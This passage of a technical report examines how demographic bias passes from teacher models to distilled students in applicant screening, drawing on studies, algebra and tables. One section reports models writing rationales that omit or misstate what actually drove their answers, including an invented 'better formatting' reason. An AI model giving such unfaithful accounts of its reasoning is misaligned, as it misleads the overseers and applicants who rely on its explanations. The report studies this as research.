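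Kabra and colleagues sorted reasoning by whether it had led to a correct answer. Llama got 70 percent of ambiguous age questions right after training on reasoning that had led to correct answers, 54 percent after training on all the reasoning, and 16 percent after training only on reasoning that had led to wrong answers. They infer that flawed reasoning introduces bias. But the last model also got only 16 percent of the disambiguated age questions right, so it had mostly learned to give wrong answers. Engineers can't sort a teacher's reasons about an applicant's promise this way, because they have no correct answers to check them against.

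### Whether the reasons match the answer

Discarding biased rationales works only if the rationales show what caused the verdict. In 2023, Miles Turpin and three colleagues showed that rationales may not do this. In one test, they gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and justified the choice step by step without mentioning the pattern. On questions like those in BBQ, the models also justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

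In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased answers come with biased reasoning. Five small open models answered BBQ questions and explained their reasoning, and Llama 3 70B labeled each piece of reasoning as biased or not. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and category. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

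The true correlation between biased answers and biased reasoning may be stronger than this. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including "unknown" when the text gave the answer, and there is no reason to expect biased reasoning behind such a cautious mistake. Errors in the labels would also weaken the measured correlation.

Inserting biased reasoning into the prompt made all five models' answers worse, while unbiased reasoning generally improved them, though less so when it came from a different model. Reasons therefore affect answers, at least when the model reads them first. Part of this effect is trivial, because reasoning usually points to one of the options.

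Wu and colleagues took questions that the instruction-tuned Llama had answered correctly and R1's Llama student had not, and gave the instruction-tuned model the student's reasoning. Its accuracy on them fell to 5 percent. When they deleted every step that GPT-4o had rated as biased, accuracy rose to 57 percent. But GPT-4o had seen the correct answer when it rated the steps, so it may have marked some as biased because they argued for the wrong option.

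*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, avoids both problems. It counts an answer as biased only if the answer is wrong and matches the stereotype, and it uses a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to look for six behaviors in the reasoning. One is a group assumption, such as "maybe the obese guy is too lazy to play". Another is overthinking, which means repeated doubt or returning to the same options more than three times. Two people labeled about 100 examples to check the judge before it labeled 250,976 pieces of reasoning.

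The researchers analyzed about half of these, from two Qwen3 models whose answers were biased 0.72 percent of the time. Overthinking was the best predictor of a biased answer. Group assumptions were not a significant predictor overall, but they predicted bias much more strongly on ambiguous questions (an odds ratio of 4.88 for the interaction). When overthinking occurred with a group assumption or with outside claims about a group, 30 percent of answers were biased, more than 40 times the overall rate.

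Judging applicants resembles the ambiguous questions more than the disambiguated ones, because a résumé rarely settles whether someone will do well. Stereotypes in a teacher's reasons may therefore be a useful warning sign when it judges applicants, but a simple search for them would miss a lot. When Ramineni and colleagues had a judge model rate reasoning for bias in the usual way, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.19 with biased answers from a third model, GPT-OSS-120B. Describing the riskier behaviors in the prompt raised the correlation to between 0.08 and 0.41. Cautious wording doesn't guarantee a fair answer either. With a plain prompt, reasoning that acknowledged possible bias but also included overthinking and outside claims about groups led to biased answers 34 times as often as usual.

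The study includes one test on judgments about real people. GPT-OSS-120B predicted whether 500 American defendants would reoffend, and the researchers calculated how much each prediction contributed to the difference in error rates between Black and White defendants. The judge's ratings of the reasoning correlated at 0.38 with these contributions. However, only predictions of reoffending can contribute under the researchers' formula, so the judge may have been detecting reasoning that led to such predictions, whatever the defendant's race.

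All of this reasoning comes before the answer. A rationale that a model writes after its score can't have influenced that score, and there is even less reason to expect it to mention the real cause. In Castleman and colleagues' hiring test, one stated reason was "better formatting" that didn't exist, which shows how arbitrary such reasons can be.

### Tone in résumé summaries

A rationale can also favor someone without giving a false or stereotyped reason. To separate facts from evaluation, Nghiem and colleagues had models summarize résumés in three sentences on the applicant's experience and a fourth on how well it fitted the job. They instructed the models to refer to the applicant neutrally and gave them the same résumé under eight names, which suggested men and women of four racial or ethnic groups.

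The evaluation rarely changed sharply with the name, and most of the cases in which it did came from the three open models rather than GPT-4o-mini. In one, Llama summarized an application for a chief executive's job under two names. The summary said the applicant had "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, and cited "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when it was a Black man's. A classifier that estimates how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first summary 0.08 and the second 0.90.

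Two judge models then rated each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, based on the résumé, the evaluative sentence or the full summary. The table shows results for summaries written by Gemma.

| Judge | What it read | Gap between highest and lowest of eight ratings | Sets with a gap of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% |
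| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% |

Ratings based on the résumé favored some groups over others. Ratings based only on the evaluative sentence were less stable, but they favored no group when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

The summaries almost never included the applicant's name, which would explain why the direction of the bias disappeared. The judge could react to the name only through its effect on the wording, so the result is more informative about rationales. In this test, wording alone carried almost no consistent preference for any group.

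Most of the instability wasn't specific to names, either. Of the summaries whose evaluations changed sharply with the name, between 72 and 88 percent also had evaluations that changed sharply when the same model summarized the same résumé twice under the same name. The full summary mostly restored stability, except where the tone had varied most. In the 10 percent of cases with the largest differences in how much the applicant seemed to take charge, 15.2 percent of full summaries still led to gaps of 2 points or more, compared with 7.2 percent of résumés.

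### A thousand pairs of rationales

Suppose a teacher model reads the same bookkeeper's résumé under two names, Claire Jensen and Latoya Jensen, and gives both a score of 74. One rationale is "She ran the books for two shops and has a firm command of payroll and tax." The other is "She kept the books for two shops and is familiar with payroll and tax." The facts are the same, but the first rationale is more favorable.

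Now suppose the training data contains 1,000 such pairs, each with a different résumé and with one warm and one cool rationale. If a share $s$ of the applicants with names like Claire's get the warm version, and the student gives it probability $p$ for those applicants, the average rationale loss at the point where the wordings diverge is

$$-\,s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $p = s$, so training pushes the student toward the teacher's own frequencies. If the warm version goes to each kind of name 500 times in 1,000 pairs, the student learns to write it half the time for both. If it goes to names like Claire 600 times and to names like Latoya 400 times, the student learns a difference of 20 percentage points. A split that uneven would almost never arise by chance.

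If the student produces its score and rationale as separate tasks, the rationale's tone can affect the score only through the weights the tasks share. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

If the student writes its rationale before the score, the rationale's tone can affect the score directly. The teacher's warm rationales for other applicants probably came with higher scores, and the student may have learned from them to add, say, 5 points after warm wording. With the 600–400 split, applicants with names like Claire's would then score 1 point higher on average (20 percent of 5). With the even split, the average gap would be zero, but two equally qualified applicants would still be 5 points apart half the time.

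The summaries that Nghiem and colleagues collected look more like the even split. Another teacher could produce the uneven split, and a reviewer who read its 2,000 rationales one at a time would approve them all, because each is accurate and none mentions a name. To find the pattern, the reviewer would have to count how often each group gets the warmer wording.

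## Why a student could exaggerate a teacher's bias

The student in the example above learns the teacher's frequencies exactly, so its bias is the same size as the teacher's. Real students copy less exactly. They usually have fewer parameters than the teacher, they may have to give a single verdict, and they learn some cues sooner than others. Each of these factors can make a student's group gap larger or smaller than the teacher's, depending on the conditions. The arguments come from algebra and from experiments on simple models, mostly image classifiers, so they show only what could happen in a language model.

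### Committing to the likelier verdict

Suppose a teacher recommends 60 percent of the candidates in group A and 40 percent of equally qualified candidates in group B. Suppose also that a student trained on these verdicts can recognize a candidate's group but nothing else that predicts the teacher's verdict. The student learns that the probability of a recommendation is 60 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B. If it then outputs the more likely verdict for each candidate, it recommends everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100.

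Soft labels alone don't prevent this exaggeration. With enough cases, the student learns the same 60 and 40 percent from hard labels as from soft ones. The gap grows afterwards, when the student turns its probabilities into verdicts. It stays at 20 points if the student learns from soft labels and draws each verdict at random according to its probabilities. But few employers would accept random verdicts, since the same application could pass one day and fail the next. Giving recruiters the probability as a score doesn't help if they sort by it, because every A candidate (0.6) ranks above every B candidate (0.4).

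The same thing can happen to rationales. With the uneven split above, a student that always writes the more likely wording would use the warm version for every Claire and the cool version for every Latoya, if nothing else in the résumés predicted the tone.

A student that always gives the teacher's more common verdict for a group can also hide a gap between groups. If the teacher recommends 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, the student recommends everyone in both.

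Most students can see more than a candidate's group. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how often an ideal classifier says "yes" when its evidence is imperfect:

$$P(\text{yes}) = 1-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(c+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(c-\tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad c=-\frac{1}{D}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the true share of "yes" cases, and $D$ is the distance between the average evidence for "yes" and "no" cases, in standard deviations. $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If 75 percent of cases are "yes" and $D$ is 0.5, the classifier outputs "yes" about 99 percent of the time.

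Leino and colleagues were studying how often a model predicts a class overall. Applying their formula to groups A and B separately gives the student's gap:

| Evidence the student has besides group ($D$) | Agreement with the teacher | Student's gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100 points |
| 0.5 | 63% | 60 points |
| 1 | 71% | 35 points |
| 2 | 85% | 23 points |
| 3 | 93% | 21 points |

So a student that copies its teacher well exaggerates the teacher's bias very little in this way. The résumé-matching student that Chekin and colleagues built agreed with its teacher 88.6 percent of the time. At that rate, a 20-point gap would grow by about 2 points in this simplified setting. The effect could be larger in borderline cases if the student relies on group membership to decide them.

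Some apparent exaggeration comes from sampling the teacher's verdicts but taking the student's more likely verdict each time. If the teacher's pass rates of 60 and 40 percent come from sampling, so that the same candidate sometimes passes and sometimes fails, a teacher that always gives its more likely verdict also has a gap of 100 points. An auditor should choose verdicts the same way for both models.

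A badly placed cutoff can also exaggerate bias. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) reexamined a model that labeled 75.6 percent of images as showing a man when 71.2 percent did. When they moved the cutoff so that the two rates matched, an older measure of bias amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Moving the cutoff to match the rates wouldn't work in the 60–40 example, because every cutoff between 40 and 60 percent gives the same verdicts.

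Sampling preserves the gap only if the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and often they don't. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon et al., 2023) compared these probabilities across more than 20 combinations of data and architecture. In most language tasks, the student was even more confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher was confident, except in some pairs with different architectures. This happened even when the student was the same size as its teacher, so limited capacity can't fully explain it.

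Overconfidence can widen a gap or narrow it. Suppose the student turns the teacher's 90 percent into 96, its 80 into 89 and its 10 into 4. A gap between 90 and 10 percent grows from 80 points to 92, but a gap between 90 and 80 shrinks from 10 points to 7.

### Reading qualifications less well

A small student may also miss details that the teacher notices, such as the difference between preparing a payroll and checking one. Suppose the teacher's score is

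$$t = \alpha q + \beta g$$

where $q$ is the applicant's qualification and $g$ is 0 or 1 depending on their group. The teacher's bias is $\beta$, the difference in score between two equally qualified people. The student sees the group clearly but sees only a blurred version of the qualification, $x = q + u$, where $u$ is random error.

When evidence is blurred, the best guess lies between the evidence and the average. Let $\mu$ be the average qualification in group 0 and $\mu + \delta$ the average in group 1. If qualifications and errors are normally distributed, the best guess is

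$$E[q \mid x, g] = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)(\mu + \delta g)$$

The reliability $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in $x$ within a group that reflects real differences in qualification. At $\lambda = 1$ the student reads perfectly and ignores the group average, and at $\lambda = 0$ it relies on the average entirely. Putting this guess into the teacher's formula gives the student's score:

$$\hat t = \alpha\lambda x + \big[\beta + \alpha(1-\lambda)\delta\big]\,g + \text{constant}$$

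With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the student's weight on group is $0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, three times the teacher's. Two applications that differ only in the cue to group get scores 0.3 apart.

Comparing the two groups' average scores would not reveal this, because the gap is $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$ for the teacher and $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6$ for the student. The student gives less weight to qualifications and more to group, and the two changes cancel out in the averages.

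A control student trained on unbiased human labels would have the same difficulty reading, and its weight on group would be 0.2. The distilled student therefore inherits 0.1 from its teacher, which is all of the teacher's bias. The 0.2 by which it amplifies that bias comes from weak reading and from the difference between groups in the training cases, so switching to an unbiased teacher would remove only the 0.1.

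The student's gap depends on the direction of $\delta$ as well as its size. If the group the teacher favors is less qualified on average, the two effects oppose each other. At $\delta = -0.25$ the student's gap disappears, and at $\delta = -0.5$ it is as large as the teacher's but favors the other group. If the groups are equally qualified on average, weak reading adds nothing to the gap.

Economists have studied this problem in employers. In 1972, Edmund Phelps described an employer who sees an imperfect test score and combines it with the average for the applicant's group. This is a form of statistical discrimination, which *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) distinguishes from discrimination caused by dislike of a group. The employer only wants an accurate estimate, just as the student is trained only to match the teacher's score.

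*Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) objects that Phelps's model doesn't describe economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. But it also shows that a worker from the group with the lower average earns less than an equally able worker from the other group. This report uses the second comparison to define a demographic stereotype.

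Their defense also assumes that employers know the true group averages, since those who were wrong would lose out to competitors. A student learns its averages from its training cases. If a hospital's past applicants included few experienced men, a student trained on them could give lower ratings to men who apply elsewhere, and using the student would not correct the mistake.

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved that this kind of reliance on group persists in linear regression even with unlimited data. Adding noise to real data increased the disparities they measured for school grades and crime rates, where the groups differed, but not for law students, where the groups were similar. They also found that when the groups become similar in a new population, a model that uses group information keeps treating otherwise equal people differently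 for some time.

If the model can't see a person's group, it judges equals from different groups the same. But it also pulls everyone toward one overall average, so it underestimates the group with the higher average and overestimates the other.

Phelps also considered groups with equal averages but tests that are less reliable for one of them. Suppose both groups average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the teacher judges everyone perfectly and passes the 6.7 percent of each group who score above 65. A student whose reliability is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second passes 4.7 percent of the first and 1.7 percent of the second. The student gives both groups the same average score, but it scores fewer of the second group's strong candidates above 65. This could happen to applicants who write in a dialect that the student has rarely seen, even if the teacher is unbiased.

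### Learning the easier cue

Group membership may also be easier to learn than the quality the student is supposed to judge. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects image classifiers. They randomly labeled types of object "positive" or "negative" and inverted the colors of some images, more often the negative ones. The inverted images formed one group and the rest formed the other. A network could learn to recognize inversion almost perfectly, but it took much longer to learn to recognize the objects.

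When inversion was partly related to the correct answer, the networks relied on it more than the training labels justified. This over-reliance was strongest early in training and declined as the networks learned to recognize the objects. When the researchers made inversion the answer and the object the group, the networks instead reduced the bias early in training. In another test, the researchers blended two photographs, one showing the answer and the other the group. The networks amplified the bias only when the group photograph was clearly more visible.

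Medium-sized networks amplified bias least. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on whichever cue is easiest to detect, while large ones have the capacity to learn both cues and use group membership to become more confident. More training data generally reduced amplification, but networks trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they failed to learn the bias.

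Hall and colleagues used Wang and Russakovsky's measure. For a single yes-or-no verdict, it is

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} s_a\big[\hat P(\text{yes}\mid a) - P(\text{yes}\mid a)\big]$$

The bracket compares the model's rate of "yes" verdicts for group $a$ with the rate in the training labels, and $|A|$ is the number of groups. The sign $s_a$ is $+1$ if the labels favor that group and $-1$ if they don't. A student that turns "yes" rates of 60 and 40 percent into 100 and 0 scores 0.4, half the growth in the gap between the two groups. The measure is called directional because it separates the effect of group on the verdict from the reverse error, such as guessing that someone is a man because the photograph shows a keyboard.

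A model that scores zero can still be biased, because zero means that it copied the bias in its labels. Wang and Russakovsky calculated almost no amplification for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, although it wrongly flagged one racial group much more often than another. The measure also doesn't compare people with equal qualifications, so it could miss a student that judges qualifications less accurately than its teacher and relies on group membership instead. The score can vary considerably between training runs that produce equally accurate models.

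A group may also differ from others in many small ways that are each only weakly informative. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, gives such weak cues too much weight when data is scarce. In one artificial dataset, two equally common classes each had one strong cue, but 1,000 weak cues all pointed to one of the classes. The model predicted that class 24 percentage points too often, and the excess shrank with more data. On photographs of celebrities, a network applied the label "attractive" 7.7 percentage points too often. Keeping only the network's most influential features reduced the excess to 0.2 points without lowering accuracy.

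These results concern classes rather than groups, but dialect has a similar structure. "Ain't", a missing "is" and a double negative may each predict a slightly lower score from the teacher. A student trained on few examples could overestimate each effect and penalize text that combines these features more than the teacher does.

Distillation itself may strengthen the preference for prominent patterns. Nagarajan and colleagues proved this for linear regression and observed it in small neural networks. Suppose a teacher has learned 95 percent of the strongest pattern in the data and 50 percent of a weaker one. A student that trains on its outputs for the same length of time learns 95 and 50 percent of what the teacher learned, or about 90 percent of the strong pattern and 25 percent of the weak one. If the strong pattern is group and the weak one is skill, the student's gap between groups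 is slightly smaller than the teacher's, but group counts for much more relative to skill, which matters when an employer ranks applicants.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analyzed model size mathematically in a simplified, linear version of a neural network. They compared one model trained on two groups with separate models trained on each:

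$$\text{ADD} = \frac{\text{difference in error between groups, one shared model}}{\text{difference in error between groups, separate models}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model amplifies the difference. In the experiments on training time, the ratio was generally above 1 when the model had more parameters than training examples, and usually below 1 when it had fewer. Strong regularization, which penalizes large weights, or stopping training early kept the ratio near 1 in both cases.

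This may not contradict Hall and colleagues' finding that small networks amplify bias, because Subramonian and colleagues measure differences in error, and a model can make larger errors for one group without scoring it lower. Their comparison also doesn't include a teacher. Their theory is a reason to vary a student's size and training time in an experiment, but it doesn't predict how these would affect the gap in scores between groups.

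### Where language models differ

Of these explanations, weak reading depends least on the type of model. The algebra above is linear, but any student can predict its teacher's scores more accurately by using group averages when it can't judge an individual. Malt's freelancer model, for example, learns by reducing squared error, which rewards this kind of best guess.

The assumption that errors are random is less realistic for text. A student might consistently mistake hedging for lack of skill, or underestimate anyone who writes in an unfamiliar dialect. Aigner and Cain note that a constant error of this kind does no harm if the employer knows about it and adds the points back. A student could learn the same correction from its teacher's scores, but only with enough examples, and such dialects are rare in most training data.

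Hall and colleagues' explanation requires that a person's group be easy to recognize, and for language models it often is. A first name or a few sentences in dialect can be enough, while judging whether someone would make a good manager is hard. A person's group may not be easy to recognize from subtler cues, since the open models in Chen and Xiao's tests often misjudged an applicant's background when the cues were faint.

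An easy cue also matters only if it helps predict the teacher's scores. Recent teachers treat names associated with different groups almost equally, so names add little to a student's predictions unless the groups differ in qualifications. Teachers penalize African American English much more, so there is more bias for a student to amplify.

The image classifiers in Hall and colleagues' main experiments started with no knowledge, so they first learned whatever was easiest. A language-model student knows something about dialect and bookkeeping before distillation starts. It may therefore skip the early phase in which amplification was strongest, or start with a stereotype from pretraining. Hall and colleagues tested only images and two-way choices, and left language models to future work.

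The teacher's rationales could reduce weak reading. If they help the student detect relevant experience, the student's reliability might rise from 0.6 to 0.8, which would lower its weight on group in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.2. The benefit would be smaller if the rationales described equally qualified people differently.

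## Experiments that compare a biased teacher with its student

In theory, a student's gap can be larger or smaller than its teacher's, so researchers have to measure it. In the simplest experiments, researchers train a student to match a teacher's probabilities, then test both models for the same bias. Several of these experiments have no control student. Most used image classifiers or small language models that are now several years old, and few measured judgments of people.

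### A fair classifier that copied an unfair one

The clearest case of inheritance is the face experiment by Ojha and colleagues, in which a fair gender classifier became less fair after copying an unfair one. The photographs came from FairFace, which covers seven racial groups. Teacher and student had the same small architecture, so a lack of capacity can't explain the result. The researchers reported the accuracies only in a graph and averaged just two training runs, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Accuracy rose even for the race on which the teacher did poorly, so a company that checked whether distillation had lowered any group's accuracy would have missed the loss of fairness.

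To explain why a student picks up such properties, the researchers start with a linear classifier. Suppose the teacher gives a case with $m$ features the score $z = w_t \cdot x + b_t$. A student that learns from correct labels only has to put each training case on the right side of the boundary, and many different weights do that. A student that copies the teacher's scores has to satisfy

$$w_s \cdot x_i + b_s = z_i$$

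for every training case $i$. Each case adds one equation, and there are $m+1$ unknowns, so $m+1$ sufficiently varied cases leave only one solution, which is the teacher's own weights. If one feature is a person's group, the student ends up with the teacher's exact weight on it. This requires training cases from more than one group, because otherwise the equations don't determine that weight.

Results for neural networks are less clear-cut. In another experiment, the teacher learned to read digits on plain, colored and photographic backgrounds, and the student learned to copy it using only plain gray digits. On colored digits, the overlap between the student's decisions and the teacher's was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for a control student (1 would mean identical decisions). The student had learned something about colored digits without seeing any, as the student in Hinton and colleagues' experiment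 did with the 3s left out of its training.

### Gender associations in DistilBERT

Early work on language models mostly concerned BERT, which Google released in 2018, and DistilBERT, a student with half as many layers. BERT learns to predict hidden words, and DistilBERT learns to copy BERT's probabilities for those words.

An earlier study had found stronger social biases in DistilBERT than in BERT. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, looked for the cause. They used a test called SEAT, which puts words into bland sentences such as "This is a [word]" and compares the vectors that the model computes for them. For a sentence $w$ with a male or female term, the test first calculates whether its vector is closer to one set of words, $A$ (such as careers), or another, $B$ (such as family):

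$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The score is the average difference in $s$ between male and female terms, in standard deviations. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a large association.

The researchers trained their own versions of DistilBERT on 30 percent of the original text. Versions with fewer layers had higher scores, with a correlation of −0.82. The researchers then changed the training of the standard version:

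| Training | Average SEAT score | Language tests (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 76.7 |
| Without BERT's probabilities | 0.70† | 75.2 |
| With a teacher debiased beforehand | 0.84 | not given |
| With mixup | 0.74 | 76.7 |

† The paper prints 0.670, but the six scores behind it average 0.697.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that both the student's small size and the copying of BERT's probabilities increase gender bias. Removing BERT's probabilities from training reduced bias overall, but nearly three-quarters of the drop came from one of the six tests, which links men's and women's names with mathematics and art, and bias rose on two tests that use pronouns. The version without BERT's probabilities is also only a partial control, because another part of its loss still aligned its internal vectors with BERT's. The tables don't include BERT's own scores, so they are evidence that the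 student inherited bias, but not that it amplified it.

Mixup is the researchers' remedy. It applies to ten pairs of words, such as "he" and "she". When one of them appears in the training text, the student receives a random blend of both words and has to match the same blend of the teacher's outputs:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_{\text{male}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{female}}, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_{\text{male}} + (1-\lambda)y_{\text{female}}$$

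The student then has less chance to learn how BERT treats the two words differently. Mixup lowered the average score more than debiasing the teacher did, and it didn't hurt performance on the language tests. But it needs a list of paired words, and nobody could write one for dialect or tone.

### More measures and more sizes

In *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of biases. They trained three BERT teachers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then trained students with 1 to 12 layers to copy them. They measured associations with gender, race, age and illness, using SEAT and an older test for single words. They also tested the models' answers on pairs such as "The physician bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". Neither sentence implies or rules out the other,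 so a model that labels them a contradiction is relying on a stereotype.

Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers, except on the test about illness. Bias usually peaked at 4 layers. Smaller students were mostly less biased, but they were also considerably less accurate, so they may have been too weak to learn the stereotype.

The researchers suggest that models with limited capacity tend to exploit biases in their data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 12-layer students were as large as their teachers. These students started from random weights, while the teachers had been through BERT's pretraining, and that difference may matter as much as size. When the researchers started students from some of the teacher's layers, the bias scores changed a lot. The experiments had no control student, and the scores also varied widely among the three teachers,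 which differed only in their random starting points.

Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) used the task closest to judging applicants. In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, they trained both models to guess people's occupations from short biographies. They expected DistilBERT's smaller size to make its internal representations more biased, but found no sign of this. The training data mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in prediction rates between men and women averaged 0.13 when each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and 0.42 with the original imbalance.

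DistilBERT had copied BERT only on general text, and it learned the occupations from labels. The experiment therefore tests what a distilled model brings to a new task, not what a student learns from a teacher's judgments of people.

### Temperature

*What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) tests how temperature affects bias. It compares students trained at temperatures from 1 to 40 with the teacher and a control student, using five training runs for each.

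Their best-known figure is that distillation significantly affected the accuracy of up to 41 percent of classes, though one of their tables lists 447 of 1,000, or about 45 percent, at a temperature of 20. The classes are kinds of objects in photographs, not groups of people. Some of the changes are due to chance, since a test at the 5 percent level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes even when nothing has changed.

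In one pair of models, a higher temperature made the student more like its teacher. When the temperature was raised from 2 to 10, the student differed from the control on 408 classes instead of 77, and from the teacher on 86 instead of 314.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou then turned to groups of people. One task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, with the faces grouped by age. Another was to tell whether a social media post was toxic, with posts grouped by whether they mentioned gender or race. The groups in the second task are the subjects of the posts, not their writers. The researchers used two measures:

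$$\text{DPD} = \max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a)$$

$$\text{EOD} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}}\Big[\max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid y,a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid y,a)\Big]$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model answers "yes", $y$ is the correct answer and $a$ is the group. The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap between groups in how often they get a "yes". The equalized odds difference (EOD) measures this gap among cases with the same correct answer, so it is closer to a comparison of equally qualified people.

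| Percentage points | Faces by age, EOD | Faces by age, DPD | Posts by gender, EOD | Posts by race, EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.69 | 9.41 | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| Control student | 6.11 | 10.60 | 4.79 | 6.41 |
| Student, $T=1$ | 6.02 | 9.97 | 4.35 | 6.18 |
| Student, $T=5$ | 5.39 | 9.30 | 2.97 | 3.78 |
| Student, $T=9$ | 5.14 | 9.01 | 1.28 | 2.99 |
| Student, $T=40$ | 6.05 | 10.12 | not given | not given |

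Fairness improved as the temperature rose to about 10, and on some measures the student became fairer than its teacher. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou suggest that the student learns to take more account of demographic attributes, but they don't test this. The DPD for faces is hard to interpret because 51 percent of the young faces in the training photographs were smiling, compared with 47 percent of the others. On similar photographs, even a perfect classifier would have a DPD of about 4 points.

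In every column, the teacher was fairer than the control student, so a student that moves toward the teacher becomes fairer, and a higher temperature moves it further. If the teacher had been less fair than the control, moving toward it would probably have made the student less fair. The researchers also measured how much each model's output changed between similar inputs, which is the closest they came to a matched-pair test. On this measure, the student always fell between the control and the teacher. For the posts, the student scored 0.065 at a temperature of 10, compared with 0.108 for the control and 0.032 for the teacher.

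### Why temperature has this effect, and where it stops

Suppose a teacher assigns a 99.9 percent probability that Claire's application should pass and 99 percent for Latoya's. At a temperature of 1, these soft labels are less than a point apart and give the student little signal to separate the two applications. At a temperature of 10, the labels become 67 and 61 percent, so the student can learn that the teacher favors Claire's application. A higher temperature therefore passes on small differences in the teacher's confidence, whether they reflect the applicants' skills or their names.

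The benefit shrank at temperatures above 10. At 40, the student's EOD for faces was almost back to the control's. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou explain that the teacher's probabilities become nearly equal at such high temperatures, which leaves little for the student to learn. In the example, the labels would be 54 and 53 percent.

The algebra suggests a different cause. When the temperature is high compared with the logits, the correction to each of the student's logits is approximately

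$$\frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i) \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N\,T^2}$$

where $z_i$ and $v_i$ are the student's and the teacher's logits, each measured from that model's average, and $N$ is the number of possible verdicts. The standard loss multiplies this by $T^2$, which leaves $(z_i - v_i)/N$. The temperature has dropped out, so raising it from 10 to 40 should change little, even though the labels look almost uniform.

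The loss printed in the paper has no factor of $T^2$. If the code also left it out, the soft labels had about one-sixteenth as much influence at a temperature of 40 as at 10, and the student learned mostly from the correct labels, as the control did. That would explain why the student came to resemble the control. Repeating the experiment with the factor included would test this explanation.

In either case, a high temperature is a doubtful way to block a teacher's bias. One method in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the temperature for hateful posts to do this, but at moderate temperatures the student may copy the teacher more closely.

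### Shortcuts and oversized teachers

The broadest comparison is *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, which covers four families of models in five sizes each, from tiny to large. It compares the distilled students with their teachers and with control students. The measure is the accuracy a model loses on cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on ordinary cases} - \text{accuracy where the shortcut misleads}$$

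Only one of the four datasets concerns people. In it, the model has to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and it can use gender as a shortcut. In the others, the shortcut is the landscape behind a bird, such as water behind a water bird, or the words that two sentences share. Results on these three datasets show how students treat easy cues, but they don't involve stereotypes about people.

On average, students had larger gaps between ordinary and misleading cases than their teachers did, but the size of the difference is uncertain. A summary table gives average differences between teacher and student of 5.1 points on ordinary cases, 7.3 on misleading cases and 12.7 in the gap. The gap can't change by more than the first two differences combined, which is 12.4 points, so these figures can't all describe the same tests.

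The distilled students also had larger gaps than the controls, for different reasons in text and images. With text, the gap grew because distillation improved accuracy on ordinary cases and barely changed it on misleading ones. With images, distilled students usually did worse than the controls on the hardest subgroup, by as much as 7.5 points.

A larger teacher didn't reliably help. Under standard training, the reported gap rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points when the smallest student learned from a base-sized teacher instead of a medium one. The reported gap appears to be the difference between the student's gap and the teacher's. If so, part of the increase could come from the larger teacher having a smaller gap, and the student may not have become worse.

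Transfer worked best between models of similar size. The smallest student agreed less often with larger teachers, perhaps because it couldn't represent the patterns they used. LinkedIn's smallest explanation model, too, copied its teacher better when it was distilled through an intermediate model. A student of similar size should also copy a biased teacher more closely, so closer copying helps only if the teacher is the fairer model.

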